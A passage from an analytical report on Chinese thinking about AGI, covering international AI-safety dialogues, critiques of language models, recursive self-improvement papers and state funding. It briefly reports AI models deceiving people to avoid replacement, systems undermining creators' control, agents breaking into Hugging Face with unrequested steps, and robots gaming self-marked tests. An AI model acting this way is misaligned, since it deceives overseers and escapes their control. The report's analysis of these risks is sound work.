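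| Venice, September 2024 | International plans for AI emergencies; proof of safety from developers; research on checking their claims | Yao, Xue, Zeng | Fu Ying, Tang Jie (Zhipu) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue | Fu Ying, Wei Kai (CAICT), Zhu Yibo (StepFun) |
| London, April 2026 | Protect essential services from AI cyberattacks; test models before release and delay dangerous ones; screen orders for synthetic DNA | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | |

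Ya-Qin Zhang attended the Venice meeting, but sources differ on whether he signed. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, names him as a signatory, but the IDAIS list does not. Zhou attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory helped host. He is not on the list of signatories, though two of his researchers are.

The Oxford signatories believed AI might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to be able to shut down a dangerous system and every copy of it. That is feasible when a company keeps a model on its own servers, but almost impossible with an open-weight model, which thousands of people may have downloaded. Most of China's leading companies release open-weight models. By 2026 the London signatories were describing such releases as irreversible and asking developers to remove dangerous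 biological knowledge from the training data beforehand.

In Beijing the signatories agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its makers. The first rule, which affects Chinese companies most directly, requires "explicit human approval and assistance", according to the news site Silicon UK. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the statement. Two years later Tang Jie made "fully self-training" one of the company's priorities. That is compatible with the rule as long as people approve and take part in each round of training, but a company in a hurry will be tempted to make their approval a formality.

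In 2023 the scientists wrote about what future systems might do. At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, they wrote that some existing systems already had the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

The London statement, is mostly about misuse. Its full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, and mentioned loss of control only at the end, as one of the broader risks ahead. The emphasis on misuse may make agreement easier, since a government that doubts machines will ever escape control still has reason to fear an attack on its hospitals or power grid. The signatories said the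 United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and wanted legal agreements to replace voluntary promises.

### The October 2025 call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. It would not cover less capable systems, including AGI.

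The Future of Life Institute names Yao as a signatory, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Ya-Qin Zhang also signed. The institute lists a "Peng Zhang" among company executives but doesn't name his company. The name is common, so he may not be Zhipu's chief executive.

Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang went further by supporting the ban than they had in the dialogues. A red line forbids only particular behaviour by an AI system, while the ban would stop all development of superintelligence until its conditions were met. Signing didn't commit either man to stop his own work, because neither leads an organisation that says it is building superintelligence. Eddie Wu had named superintelligence as Alibaba's goal only a month earlier, so a ban would have restricted Alibaba much more.

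### Zeng Yi in the *People's Daily*

The Party's newspaper discussed the statement on 9 January 2026 in a printed dialogue between Zeng and Peng Fei, one of its commentators. Peng asked why so many scientists and public figures wanted to hold off on superintelligence, and raised the usual objection that people had learned to manage every earlier technological revolution as the technology matured and the rules caught up. Zeng replied that no earlier tool had the potential to think for itself and surpass human intelligence. He said the changes would affect every part of society, not only areas such as jobs, privacy or education. He named the central risks as loss of control and failed alignment, which means failing to make an AI's goals match what people want.

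Zeng asked developers to treat safety as a "first principle" that nobody may remove from a model, and not to weaken safeguards to make a model more capable. He wanted new alignment methods, an international body with the power to act, and for people to stop thinking of AI as an arms race. He thought it better to slow down slightly and secure the foundations than to rush into a danger that humanity could not recover from.

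The dialogue gave Zeng's view an official platform, but very little of what he said conflicts with Party policy. He called AGI a tool with broad uses, recommended China's proposals for governing AI to the rest of the world, and asked for a slight slowdown rather than a prohibition.

He also placed the main duty to prevent reckless development on "developed countries" with advanced technology. China officially considers itself a developing country, so a Chinese reader would think first of the United States. The English excerpts that China Daily printed in February place the duty on "countries with advanced AI technologies", which include China. They also leave out his most concrete evidence, the research on models that deceive people to avoid being replaced.

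### Whether the five are representative

Critics object that a few eminent people with foreign connections do not represent Chinese researchers. Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. Ya-Qin Zhang is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a status for scientists who are not Chinese citizens, and Zeng served on a United Nations advisory body. The organisation that runs the dialogues is based abroad and invites people who already take the subject seriously, so readers cannot tell from its lists of signatories how common their view is in China. Surveys of ordinary researchers are better evidence.

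Chinese experts who discuss AI safety are probably not doing so mainly to impress foreigners. Most of the remarks Logogram collected were in Chinese, many from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Logogram does find it plausible that some experts speak partly to join a global class of far-sighted scientists.

Defenders reply that a small group can matter a great deal if officials listen to it. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety from a few worried scientists in the late 2010s to the association founded in 2025, which gives Yao, Xue and Fu Ying a prominent role. The association advises the government, though its exact relationship to the state is unclear. Others besides the five share the concern. Wei Kai and a colleague, who signed in Shanghai, work for the industry ministry's research institute. In July 2025 Zheng Nanning warned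 that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. He had lectured the Politburo on AI three months earlier, though it is unclear whether he gave the same warning there.

It is easier to show that the scientists had access to Chinese officials than that they influenced them. After the Beijing meeting of March 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers. Six months later, the first AI Safety Governance Framework described a future AI that might copy itself and seek power, two of the dangers the scientists had named. The officials may have taken the idea from the scientists, but the experts who drafted the framework could also have found it in international AI safety research, where it had been familiar for years.

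## Researchers who seek another route to AGI, and what surveys show

Some Chinese scientists want AGI but doubt that larger language models will produce it. A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) gathered statements by senior scientists and found much scepticism that language models could reach AGI by themselves. Most of these scientists want to add something to language models, and only a few want to replace them.

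The table draws on that report and on an essay by Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026).

| Researcher | Place of language models | What else AGI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun, Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | A dead end | Values, causal reasoning, life among people |
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Not the route | A structure like the brain's |
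| Huang Tiejun, Peking University | One of three routes, to be merged | Brain-inspired AI and robots |
| Zhang Bo, Tsinghua University | The first of three stages | Agents in virtual worlds, then robots |
| Ya-Qin Zhang, Tsinghua University | One component | Knowledge of how the physical world works |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Worth scaling further, but not sufficient | Contact with the world, hints from the brain |
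| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua University | The core foundation | Embodied AI |

### The case against language models alone

A language model learns which words tend to occur together, so it can repeat what people have written about a wet glass without having held one. Ya-Qin Zhang says such models can't "truly understand the physical world". Huang describes their abilities as "static emergence based on big data", meaning that they come from a fixed collection of material. He thinks AGI will also need to take in information from several senses in real time. If he is right, more text won't supply what is missing, because people never wrote much of it down, including things most people know but few could explain, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

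Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complains that language models use too much data and computing power. He also says they are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The same connections store many skills, so training for one can disturb the others. A company can counter this by mixing old material with the new and training again, but that takes more computing power. Critics call the language-model approach "big data, small task", because a model may train on trillions of words or parts of words only to learn to predict the next one.

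Zheng also says the models reason poorly and can't detect their own errors or identify the causes. Hannas and colleagues trace false answers to the way neural networks generalise. A network fills the gaps between its training examples and has no separate store of facts to check the result against, so the process that produces a correct new sentence can also produce a false one. Zhu and several colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that language models rely on the meanings of words rather than reasoning with symbols. Someone who understands the rule "all A are B" can apply it whatever A and B stand for, but a model that relies on meaning will do better when the words are familiar.

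Finally, Zhu objects that language models have no values or goals of their own. He thinks they lack the feelings and motives that lead people to explore and learn, so they can't decide for themselves what is worth doing.

If language models can't learn about the physical world from text, no amount of text will lead to AGI under a definition that includes physical skill. The objection about cost is weaker, because an expensive AGI would still be AGI. High cost is only a reason to prefer a cheaper method.

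### Zhu Songchun's value-driven agents

Zhu founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence on the premise that models trained on big data can't match human thinking. He compares China's work on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He sets three conditions for AGI, and the one that most shapes his design is that the system must act on its own values. He calls such a system "value-driven", in contrast to today's "data-driven" models.

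In Zhu's programme, values give an AI system its tasks and reduce the amount of data it needs. Suppose a household robot enters a kitchen without any instructions. The floor is dirty, a pan is boiling over and a toddler is reaching for a knife. A system that only follows requests would do nothing. A value-driven robot would predict the possible outcomes, judge how good or bad each would be, and give itself the task of moving the knife. If it could predict the consequences and valued the child's safety, it wouldn't need thousands of examples of toddlers and knives.

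Zhu and his colleague Peng Yujia named their test for general AI the Tong Test, after the Chinese word for "general". It assesses vision, language, cognition, movement and learning by how a system interacts with objects and people. It also assesses five kinds of value, from elementary and advanced "self-value" through two levels of social value to "group value". According to Qian, the institute wants robots to learn these values from the people they live and work among.

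Zhu presents this as a way to make AI safe. He argues that trust between people rests on shared values, and that people distrust large models because they can't be sure the models share any of their values. Hannas and colleagues expect the values to be the Party's, which they think would make Zhu's approach attractive to leaders who find language models hard to censor. That is a reasonable guess about its appeal to officials, but in the passages they quote, Zhu talks about human values, trust and people's livelihoods, not about socialism.

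One weakness of the safety argument is that a robot that learns values from examples may learn them slightly wrong, as a language model can, and a robot that sets its own tasks has more chances to act on the mistake. Scientists who fear losing control of AI worry about machines with their own goals, which is what Zhu wants to build. He could reply that a machine without values is no safer, because it will do whatever its user asks. His argument would then depend on whether anyone can check a machine's values before trusting it.

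Zhu's group has published work on parts of the programme, including a method for learning a concept from a few examples. Building a machine that meets all three of his conditions would be a much larger achievement.

### Models that imitate the brain

Zeng's team builds spiking neural networks. In an ordinary artificial network, each unit passes a number to the next layer at every step. In a spiking network, a unit adds up its inputs and sends a brief pulse only when the total passes a threshold. The timing of the pulses carries information. On a chip designed for such networks, units use very little energy between pulses, which is one answer to the objection about cost.

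Xu Bo, who directs the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming also want to change how networks learn. Most networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from an error in the answer and works backwards to adjust the connections in every layer. Xu and Pu suggest borrowing learning rules from biology, some of which depend on when neurons fire. Under one well-known rule, a connection between two neurons strengthens if the first fires just before the second and weakens if it fires just after. Each connection can then change without an error signal from the network's output. In 2023 Xu and his colleague Zhang Tielin published a brain-inspired method that they said reduced catastrophic forgetting and required little computation.

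Hannas and colleagues note that ideas from the brain have helped AI researchers before. Deep learning and reinforcement learning both drew on neuroscience, and DeepMind combined them in AlphaGo, which beat human champions at Go. Zeng makes the much stronger claim that people can build truly meaningful and beneficial AI "only by mirroring" the brain's structure and the workings of evolution. AlphaGo's success doesn't support that claim, because its designers borrowed two broad ideas and ignored most of the brain's detail.

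Zhang Bo proposes combining two older approaches to AI. According to Logogram, he describes a first generation based on hand-written rules, which were rigid, and a second that learns from data and is hard to explain or control. His "third generation" would use knowledge as well as data, algorithms and computing power. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he benefits if customers think today's systems are unreliable.

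Huang has long been interested in copying the brain, and in 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented a machine "superbrain". He forecast AGI for around 2045 both then and in 2024, so the arrival of ChatGPT in between seems to have made little difference to his timeline. He does not expect language models alone to produce AGI.

### Self-improvement through robots

Qian finds that Chinese scientists and executives tend to picture AI improving itself through contact with the physical world. Leading American laboratories, by contrast, mostly expect a fast software loop in which AI writes the code for better AI. She builds her account around a loop described by Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive:

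1. A model learns to handle language, images and basic facts about the physical world.
2. A "world model" predicts what will happen if the system takes a particular action.
3. A robot takes the action.
4. The result goes back into training, and the improved model tries again.

Others describe parts of the same loop. Zhang Bo expects language models to learn first from talking to people, then as agents in virtual worlds, and finally through robots in the physical world. Zhou Bowen also puts physical interaction last. Eddie Wu of Alibaba argues that a system can't keep improving on fixed data alone, because it contains only what people have already expressed. CSET found a similar idea among developers in Wuhan, who hope AI will become general by learning from the city's daily activity instead of the internet.

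This loop would be slower than one that runs entirely on computers. If a robot needs a minute for each attempt at a task, 10,000 attempts take about a week. A fleet of 100 robots could finish them in under two hours, so a country that makes robots cheaply would have an advantage. Chinese local governments have funded training centres where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, partly under remote control.

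Qian suggests this advantage helps to explain the belief. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips but have a large manufacturing base, so they have a reason to favour a theory of AGI in which robots matter more than computing power. She applies the same reasoning to the United States, which has more chips and less manufacturing.

Her explanation is plausible, but the chip shortage can't have started the belief, because Zhang Bo pioneered research on embodied AI in China in the 1980s, decades before the US restricted chip exports. The shortage more likely helped an existing idea spread. One way to test this would be to see whether Chinese researchers lose interest in robots as a route to AGI once they have more chips.

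Qian relies on public statements by prominent people, which can show that an idea is familiar but not how many researchers hold it. She also reports much disagreement. DeepSeek works on images and text but shows no clear interest in robots, while Zhipu puts coding agents at the centre of its plans. American organisations, including Google DeepMind, build world models too.

She also found Chinese work that looks much like the American software loop. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said it was feeding records of agents' work directly back into training. It claimed its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute described this in terms of agents and the AI+ policy, and did not mention recursive self-improvement. Qian concludes that outsiders who search only for American terms will miss such projects.

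### The "L5" papers

Some Chinese researchers used that vocabulary themselves in September 2026, when Duan and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a five-level plan for recursive self-improvement. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the first level carries out improvements that engineers have designed. At higher levels, it decides how to improve and what new information or experience it needs. At the fifth level, L5, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves, and its successors inherit the changes.

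*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), by Duan and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of L5. A system reaches "structural" L5 when it changes its own method of improvement and later versions inherit and use the change. It reaches "effective" L5 only if independent tests show that its successors are better for a comparable budget. A system could therefore reach structural L5 by rewriting its training method without getting any better. The paper leaves open whether gains can build up reliably over many generations, and it gives no date for L5.

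The paper describes a fairly clear path for software engineering and steeper obstacles for robotics, which conflicts with Qian's contrast. If the Bowen Zhou listed as an author is the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which took part, then a scientist Qian cites for the embodied view also co-wrote a forecast that software will come first.

The paper has not been peer reviewed. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the idea of AI producing ever better AI by itself "nonsense". He argues that such a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. The article also describes an experiment from earlier in 2026 in which an AI system spent four rounds improving a language model and raised its benchmark scores only modestly. Four rounds are too few to show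 whether such gains speed up or run out.

A month later, a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University applied similar levels to robots. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, write the state of a robot after *k* rounds of improvement as:

Sₖ = (Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ, Dₖ)

Θ is the robot's learned models, H is the surrounding software, such as its memory and tools, D is its stored experience, and Φ is the procedure that improves it. The next round is:

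(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

Φ appears on both sides because the procedure can change itself as well as the rest of the robot. Suppose a robot succeeds at 60 per cent of its household tasks, and 100 hours of practice under the old procedure would raise that to 70 per cent. If the robot devises a new procedure that raises it from 60 to 75 per cent in the same time, the improvement is recursive. If the robot keeps the old procedure and goes from 70 to 80 per cent in its next 100 hours, it has improved itself, but not recursively. A separate evaluator must measure the gains, using tests the robot can't read or alter, because a robot that marked its own work might learn to score well without getting better at the tasks.

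Zhou and colleagues found no robot in the literature they surveyed that had improved itself recursively in this sense. They explain that this is harder for robots than for software because sensors give a partial and noisy record of what happened, which makes it difficult to tell why an attempt failed. Each change also needs many slow trials, and a failed trial can break hardware or injure people, which restoring a backup can't undo.

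Their paper has co-authors at Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Stanford and Berkeley as well as at Chinese institutions, so research doesn't divide neatly by country. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has worked on the software loop too. Its ASI-Evolve system creates variants of AI models and changes their training and data, according to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people think, though he called himself "an outlier". The L5 papers support his view as it applies to researchers, since they show that people at leading Chinese institutions are thinking carefully about the software loop. They don't show that most of those people's colleagues expect it to work.

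### How the objections have fared since 2025

Hannas and colleagues published in January 2025, and the statements they quote are older. Newer models have weakened the objection about reasoning most. In that same month, DeepSeek released R1, a language model trained to solve mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the systems couldn't have memorised the solutions.

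Hannas and colleagues argued that nothing in theory explains why a system trained to predict the next word should learn to reason. By then developers were already adding training in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. Zhu could say the resulting progress supports him, because it came from giving models a goal and feedback, not only from making them bigger. But the improved systems are still language models, and he had listed mathematical reasoning among the things language models lack.

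The objection about learning has held up better. In the leaked 2026 transcript, DeepSeek's founder called continual learning an unsolved problem. He builds language models, so his agreement with the critics carries more weight than their own statements.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 devised steps that nobody had asked for, which weakens the claim that language models can't set tasks for themselves. But people had given the agents their overall aim, so the agents aren't what Zhu means by a system with its own values.

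The objection about the physical world still applies to robots. Zhou and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that robots depend on people to collect and review their data, and largely depend on them to diagnose unfamiliar failures. Whether this matters for AGI depends on the definition. If AGI means an AI that does most intellectual work, it could prove theorems, write software and draft contracts without a body. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in 2025, uses a different definition. According to Qian, he thinks an AGI must process data and also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. So people who agree about what a language model can do may still disagree about whether it is close to AGI.

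### How common each view is

Hannas and colleagues also looked for doubts about language models in scientific papers. They found 78 papers published since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and language models, and discarded 15 as off topic. They highlighted 24 of the remaining 63 as work on problems that keep language models from being general. This shows that most leading Chinese institutions do such research, but it doesn't show what share of researchers doubt the language-model route.

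Zhu is listed as an author on six of the 24 papers. Another comes from a team that included Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, the founders of Zhipu and Moonshot, who have since built their companies around language models. Researchers who publish on a weakness of language models may be trying to fix it.

Some influential people in China care little about which route leads to AGI. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI strategy, thinks bringing AI to everyone matters more, according to Qian. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, wants China to concentrate on practical problems.

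In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the results. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of this within 45 years. The figure was 30 years for respondents from Asia and 74 years for those from North America.

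The gap suggests that researchers from Asia, including China, were more optimistic about AI than American ones at the time, but it is weak evidence about China today. Grace and colleagues sorted people by where they took their first degree, so a Tsinghua graduate working in California counted as Asian. Forecasts have also changed a lot since. In a 2023 round with 2,778 respondents, the 50 per cent date for the same milestone was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. The 2016 survey came before large language models, so it could not cover whether they were the route to AGI.

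About four in five of the people contacted in 2016 did not reply, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI soon, and half of them answer a survey because the subject interests them, while only a quarter of the other 900 answer. Those who expect AGI soon would then be 50 of the 275 respondents, or 18 per cent, although they are only 10 per cent of the researchers. Conference surveys also miss people who publish mainly in Chinese, or who work in companies and don't publish.

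The wording of a question can matter even more than the sample. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every human task, and others when machines would be able to do every human job. The forecast date for a 50 per cent chance was 45 years away for tasks and about 120 for jobs. A machine that could do every task would presumably be able to do every job, so the difference probably comes from how people understood the questions. Zeng Yi's survey in China had separate questions on whether people can develop "strong AI" and whether they should. Someone who fears such a machine might answer yes to the first and no to the second, so a belief that AGI is possible shouldn't count as support for building it.

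## Is the Chinese state pursuing AGI?

People who say that China is racing to AGI usually make three claims: the state wants AGI, it expects AGI soon, and it is organising the country to build it first. The first can be true without the others. For example, a government may fund research on nuclear fusion because it wants cheap power, while expecting to wait 30 years and sharing the work with other countries. Foreign analysts who disagree about China are often arguing about different claims among these three.

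### The case that it is

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that AGI is a top-priority project for the Party. He thinks advanced research and the spread of applications help each other, so it is a mistake to ask which one Beijing prefers. When factories and hospitals use AI, companies earn money and the Party gains legitimacy. Advanced research gives China models and chips that no foreign government can withhold. On this view, AI+ is part of the pursuit of AGI, and its many adoption targets are not evidence that Beijing is indifferent to AGI.

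Johnson also describes a steady build-up of state support for general AI. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore the "uncharted zones" of AI. Beijing's city government backed Zhu Songchun's general-AI institute in 2020. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions for uses of general AI in December 2023, and Anhui's drew more than 300 teams. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme on five branches of general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired AI.

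Johnson's point about research and applications is sound. His evidence for the build-up is weaker, because he counts almost any ambitious AI policy as an AGI policy. At a June 2025 meeting, the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models" with models for particular industries. Johnson concludes from this that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy, but DeepSeek's and Alibaba's existing models are also general large models. He also cites Eddie Wu's prediction of AGI as evidence of what the party-state believes, although Wu speaks for Alibaba.

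*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) says that China and the United States are racing to build AGI and that China's national government shares DeepSeek's goal of building it. It adds that outsiders who watch only for huge language models may miss the race, because state-funded institutes are also trying brain-inspired AI and AI that learns from its surroundings.

### The Wuhan test bed

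Their main example is Wuhan, an inland city with about 1,000 AI companies. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI", which was to bring AI into the city's industry and science. In November 2022 Peking University led the creation of a second institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist. Its task was to build a "large-scale social simulator".

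The simulator combines data about individuals, groups and public services. Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at Zhu's Beijing institute, says it models a society of millions of people in a realistic 3D environment and estimates the long-term effects of different decisions. Officials could, for example, close a simulated metro line and see where the commuters go. Zhu also wants it to monitor the movement of people and give early warning of trouble. The developers hope the AI will use what it learns from the city to run the city better, and then learn more from the results.

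Public money supports this line of research. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic science, included realistic simulations with many agents in its guide to AGI research. Hannas and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the state backs the Wuhan simulator, but the passage they quote describes a type of research and doesn't mention Wuhan.

The Wuhan project is good evidence that some state bodies will fund an unusual route to AGI. It is weaker evidence that the national leadership wants AGI, because a city government could use a working simulator to manage crowds and watch residents even if it never became intelligent. Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from the people building it, who have reason to promise a lot. In June 2024, one of the institute's leaders said only that the "basic platform" was finished.

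The project doesn't look like a national race either. Wuhan's AI computing centre had a capacity of 0.4 exaflops in September 2024, while the whole country had 2,180 exaflops by June 2026. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) Zhu's method is supposed to need less data and computing power than a language model. That would explain why the project is small, but nearly all of China's computing power would still be used for other things.

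### The case that it is not

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke argue the opposite in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China. They say that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a large project like the Manhattan Project.

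Some observers think the real race is among American companies, which use the fear of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. This gives the companies a motive to exaggerate China's pursuit of AGI, but their claims could still be true.

Chan compares AI+ with "Internet+", a 2015 Chinese policy to spread the internet through the economy. He writes that nobody "won" the internet and that countries benefited according to how well they used it. If officials think of AI the same way, it matters less to them who builds AGI first. Arcesati, by contrast, writes that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. The two views are compatible, since a leader could think AI more important than the internet without believing that the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage.

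In early 2025 ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a dialogue between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", and judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. The sceptic quotes Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the Party's science and technology commission, as saying that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer dismisses this as diplomacy. The sceptic also notes that Baidu waited months in 2023 for permission to release its chatbot to the public. The wait shows that officials will delay a product to keep control, but Baidu could continue its research in the meantime.

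ChinaTalk and Johnson disagree less than they seem to. ChinaTalk asks whether policymakers think AI that surpasses people in nearly everything is likely within years rather than decades. The answer would be no for a government that wanted AGI but expected it in 2045. Johnson argues that the Party wants AGI and thinks it is attainable, but doesn't say when the Party expects it.

Even if the sceptics are right, China may still be competing. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a "much different war for AI supremacy", in which officials want AI used throughout the economy and kept under their control.

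### Lu Chuanying's two paths

Lu Chuanying (2026), a scholar at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, says in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* that the United States follows a "model-centric" path. It treats AGI as the final goal and relies on a few large companies to reach it by concentrating money and computing power. In Lu's account, China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure" path, in which the state links computing centres, data and places to use AI, and leaves room for several kinds of research. This path treats AGI as something to build into national development, with no single end point.

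Lu thinks the American path can produce breakthroughs faster but could leave the country stuck if its chosen method stops working. In Lu's view, the Chinese path is steadier, but it takes a lot of resources to coordinate and nobody can predict when it will produce a breakthrough. Lu's account partly supports Johnson, because it treats the spread of AI as a way towards AGI, and partly supports Chan, because China isn't relying entirely on having the best model. *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), from the American think tank FPRI, takes a similar middle position and calls China's approach "dual-track".

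Lu and Johnson make similar inferences about each other's countries. Lu traces American preparations for AGI to a 2016 White House report on AI in general, and Johnson traces Chinese preparations to the State Council's 2017 AI plan.

### What the wording supports

Lu also says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, although three months earlier the five-year plan had called for exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Lu may read the phrase as "general-purpose AI" rather than AGI, or may think that a mention in half a sentence doesn't amount to using the concept.

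If the phrase does mean AGI, the clause is evidence that the state is interested in AGI, but poor evidence that it is racing to build it. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that officials may have chosen the cautious verb "explore" because they doubt that scaling up today's models is the only route, or because they don't want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. The same plan calls for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools and basic software, but doesn't use those terms for AGI.

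Few official statements indicate whether the state expects AGI soon. The best evidence that it does is a February 2025 article in the *People's Daily* by Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". But he was giving his own view, and such a transition could take decades.

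The November 2026 *Qiushi* article about an "intelligence explosion" is similar. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article suggests that people near the leadership take the possibility seriously, but a government can prepare for a disaster without expecting it soon.

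### Money

The sceptic's first example of weak commitment is China's "AI megaproject", a state programme that predates ChatGPT. It cost about US$300 million and funded dozens of small research projects. Microsoft invested about 47 times as much in OpenAI alone.

State funding has grown since then. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan of support over five years. The Business Times' *China prepares 2 trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026) reported that government agencies were drafting a 2 trillion yuan plan for linked computing hubs across the country. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, adds that the money would be spread over five years and that 80 per cent of the technology would be Chinese. By September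 2026 the industry ministry was planning for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in data centres, networks and other information infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026).

| Spending | Total, US$ billion | Period | Per year, US$ billion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI megaproject | 0.3 | | | ChinaTalk |
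| State fund for AI start-ups | 8.2 | | | RAND |
| Bank of China support for AI | 140 | 5 years | 28 | ChinaTalk |
| Draft plan for computing hubs | 295 | 5 years | 59 | Constantin |
| Planned information infrastructure | 534 | 5 years | 107 | Exame |
| Alibaba, cloud and AI (private) | 52.4 | 3 years | 17.5 | ChinaTalk |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project (private, US) | 100 to 500 | | 100 intended | RAND; ChinaTalk |
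| Amazon, Microsoft and Google (private, US) | 206 | 2024 | 206 | ChinaTalk |

The Chinese sums may overlap, so adding them up could count some money twice. The Bank of China's total includes loans, insurance and leasing, which companies have to pay for. The hub plan was still a draft in June 2026. Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that foreigners often mistake ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements. American companies have also greatly increased their spending since 2024, so the table understates the gap.

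Even so, the sceptic's argument that funding is modest is much weaker than it was in early 2025. The draft hub plan alone would cost nearly 200 times as much each year as the whole megaproject did. But data centres serve factories as well as frontier research, so how the state divides the money is better evidence of its aims than the total.

So far the state has spread its money widely. The Bank of China's programme also covers robots, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and flying taxis. City governments planned to give start-ups computing vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000 to help them compete with the technology giants, according to OODAloop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that the state has recently made early-stage companies a priority. A government trying to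 reach AGI first would more likely give its money and chips to the few laboratories closest to building it.

Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) puts all Chinese AI investment in 2026 at $139 billion but doesn't clearly separate state from private money. It also reports that an official Party publication has warned about data centres without enough demand. Someone who expected AGI within a few years would probably worry about having too few data centres.

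### Computing power

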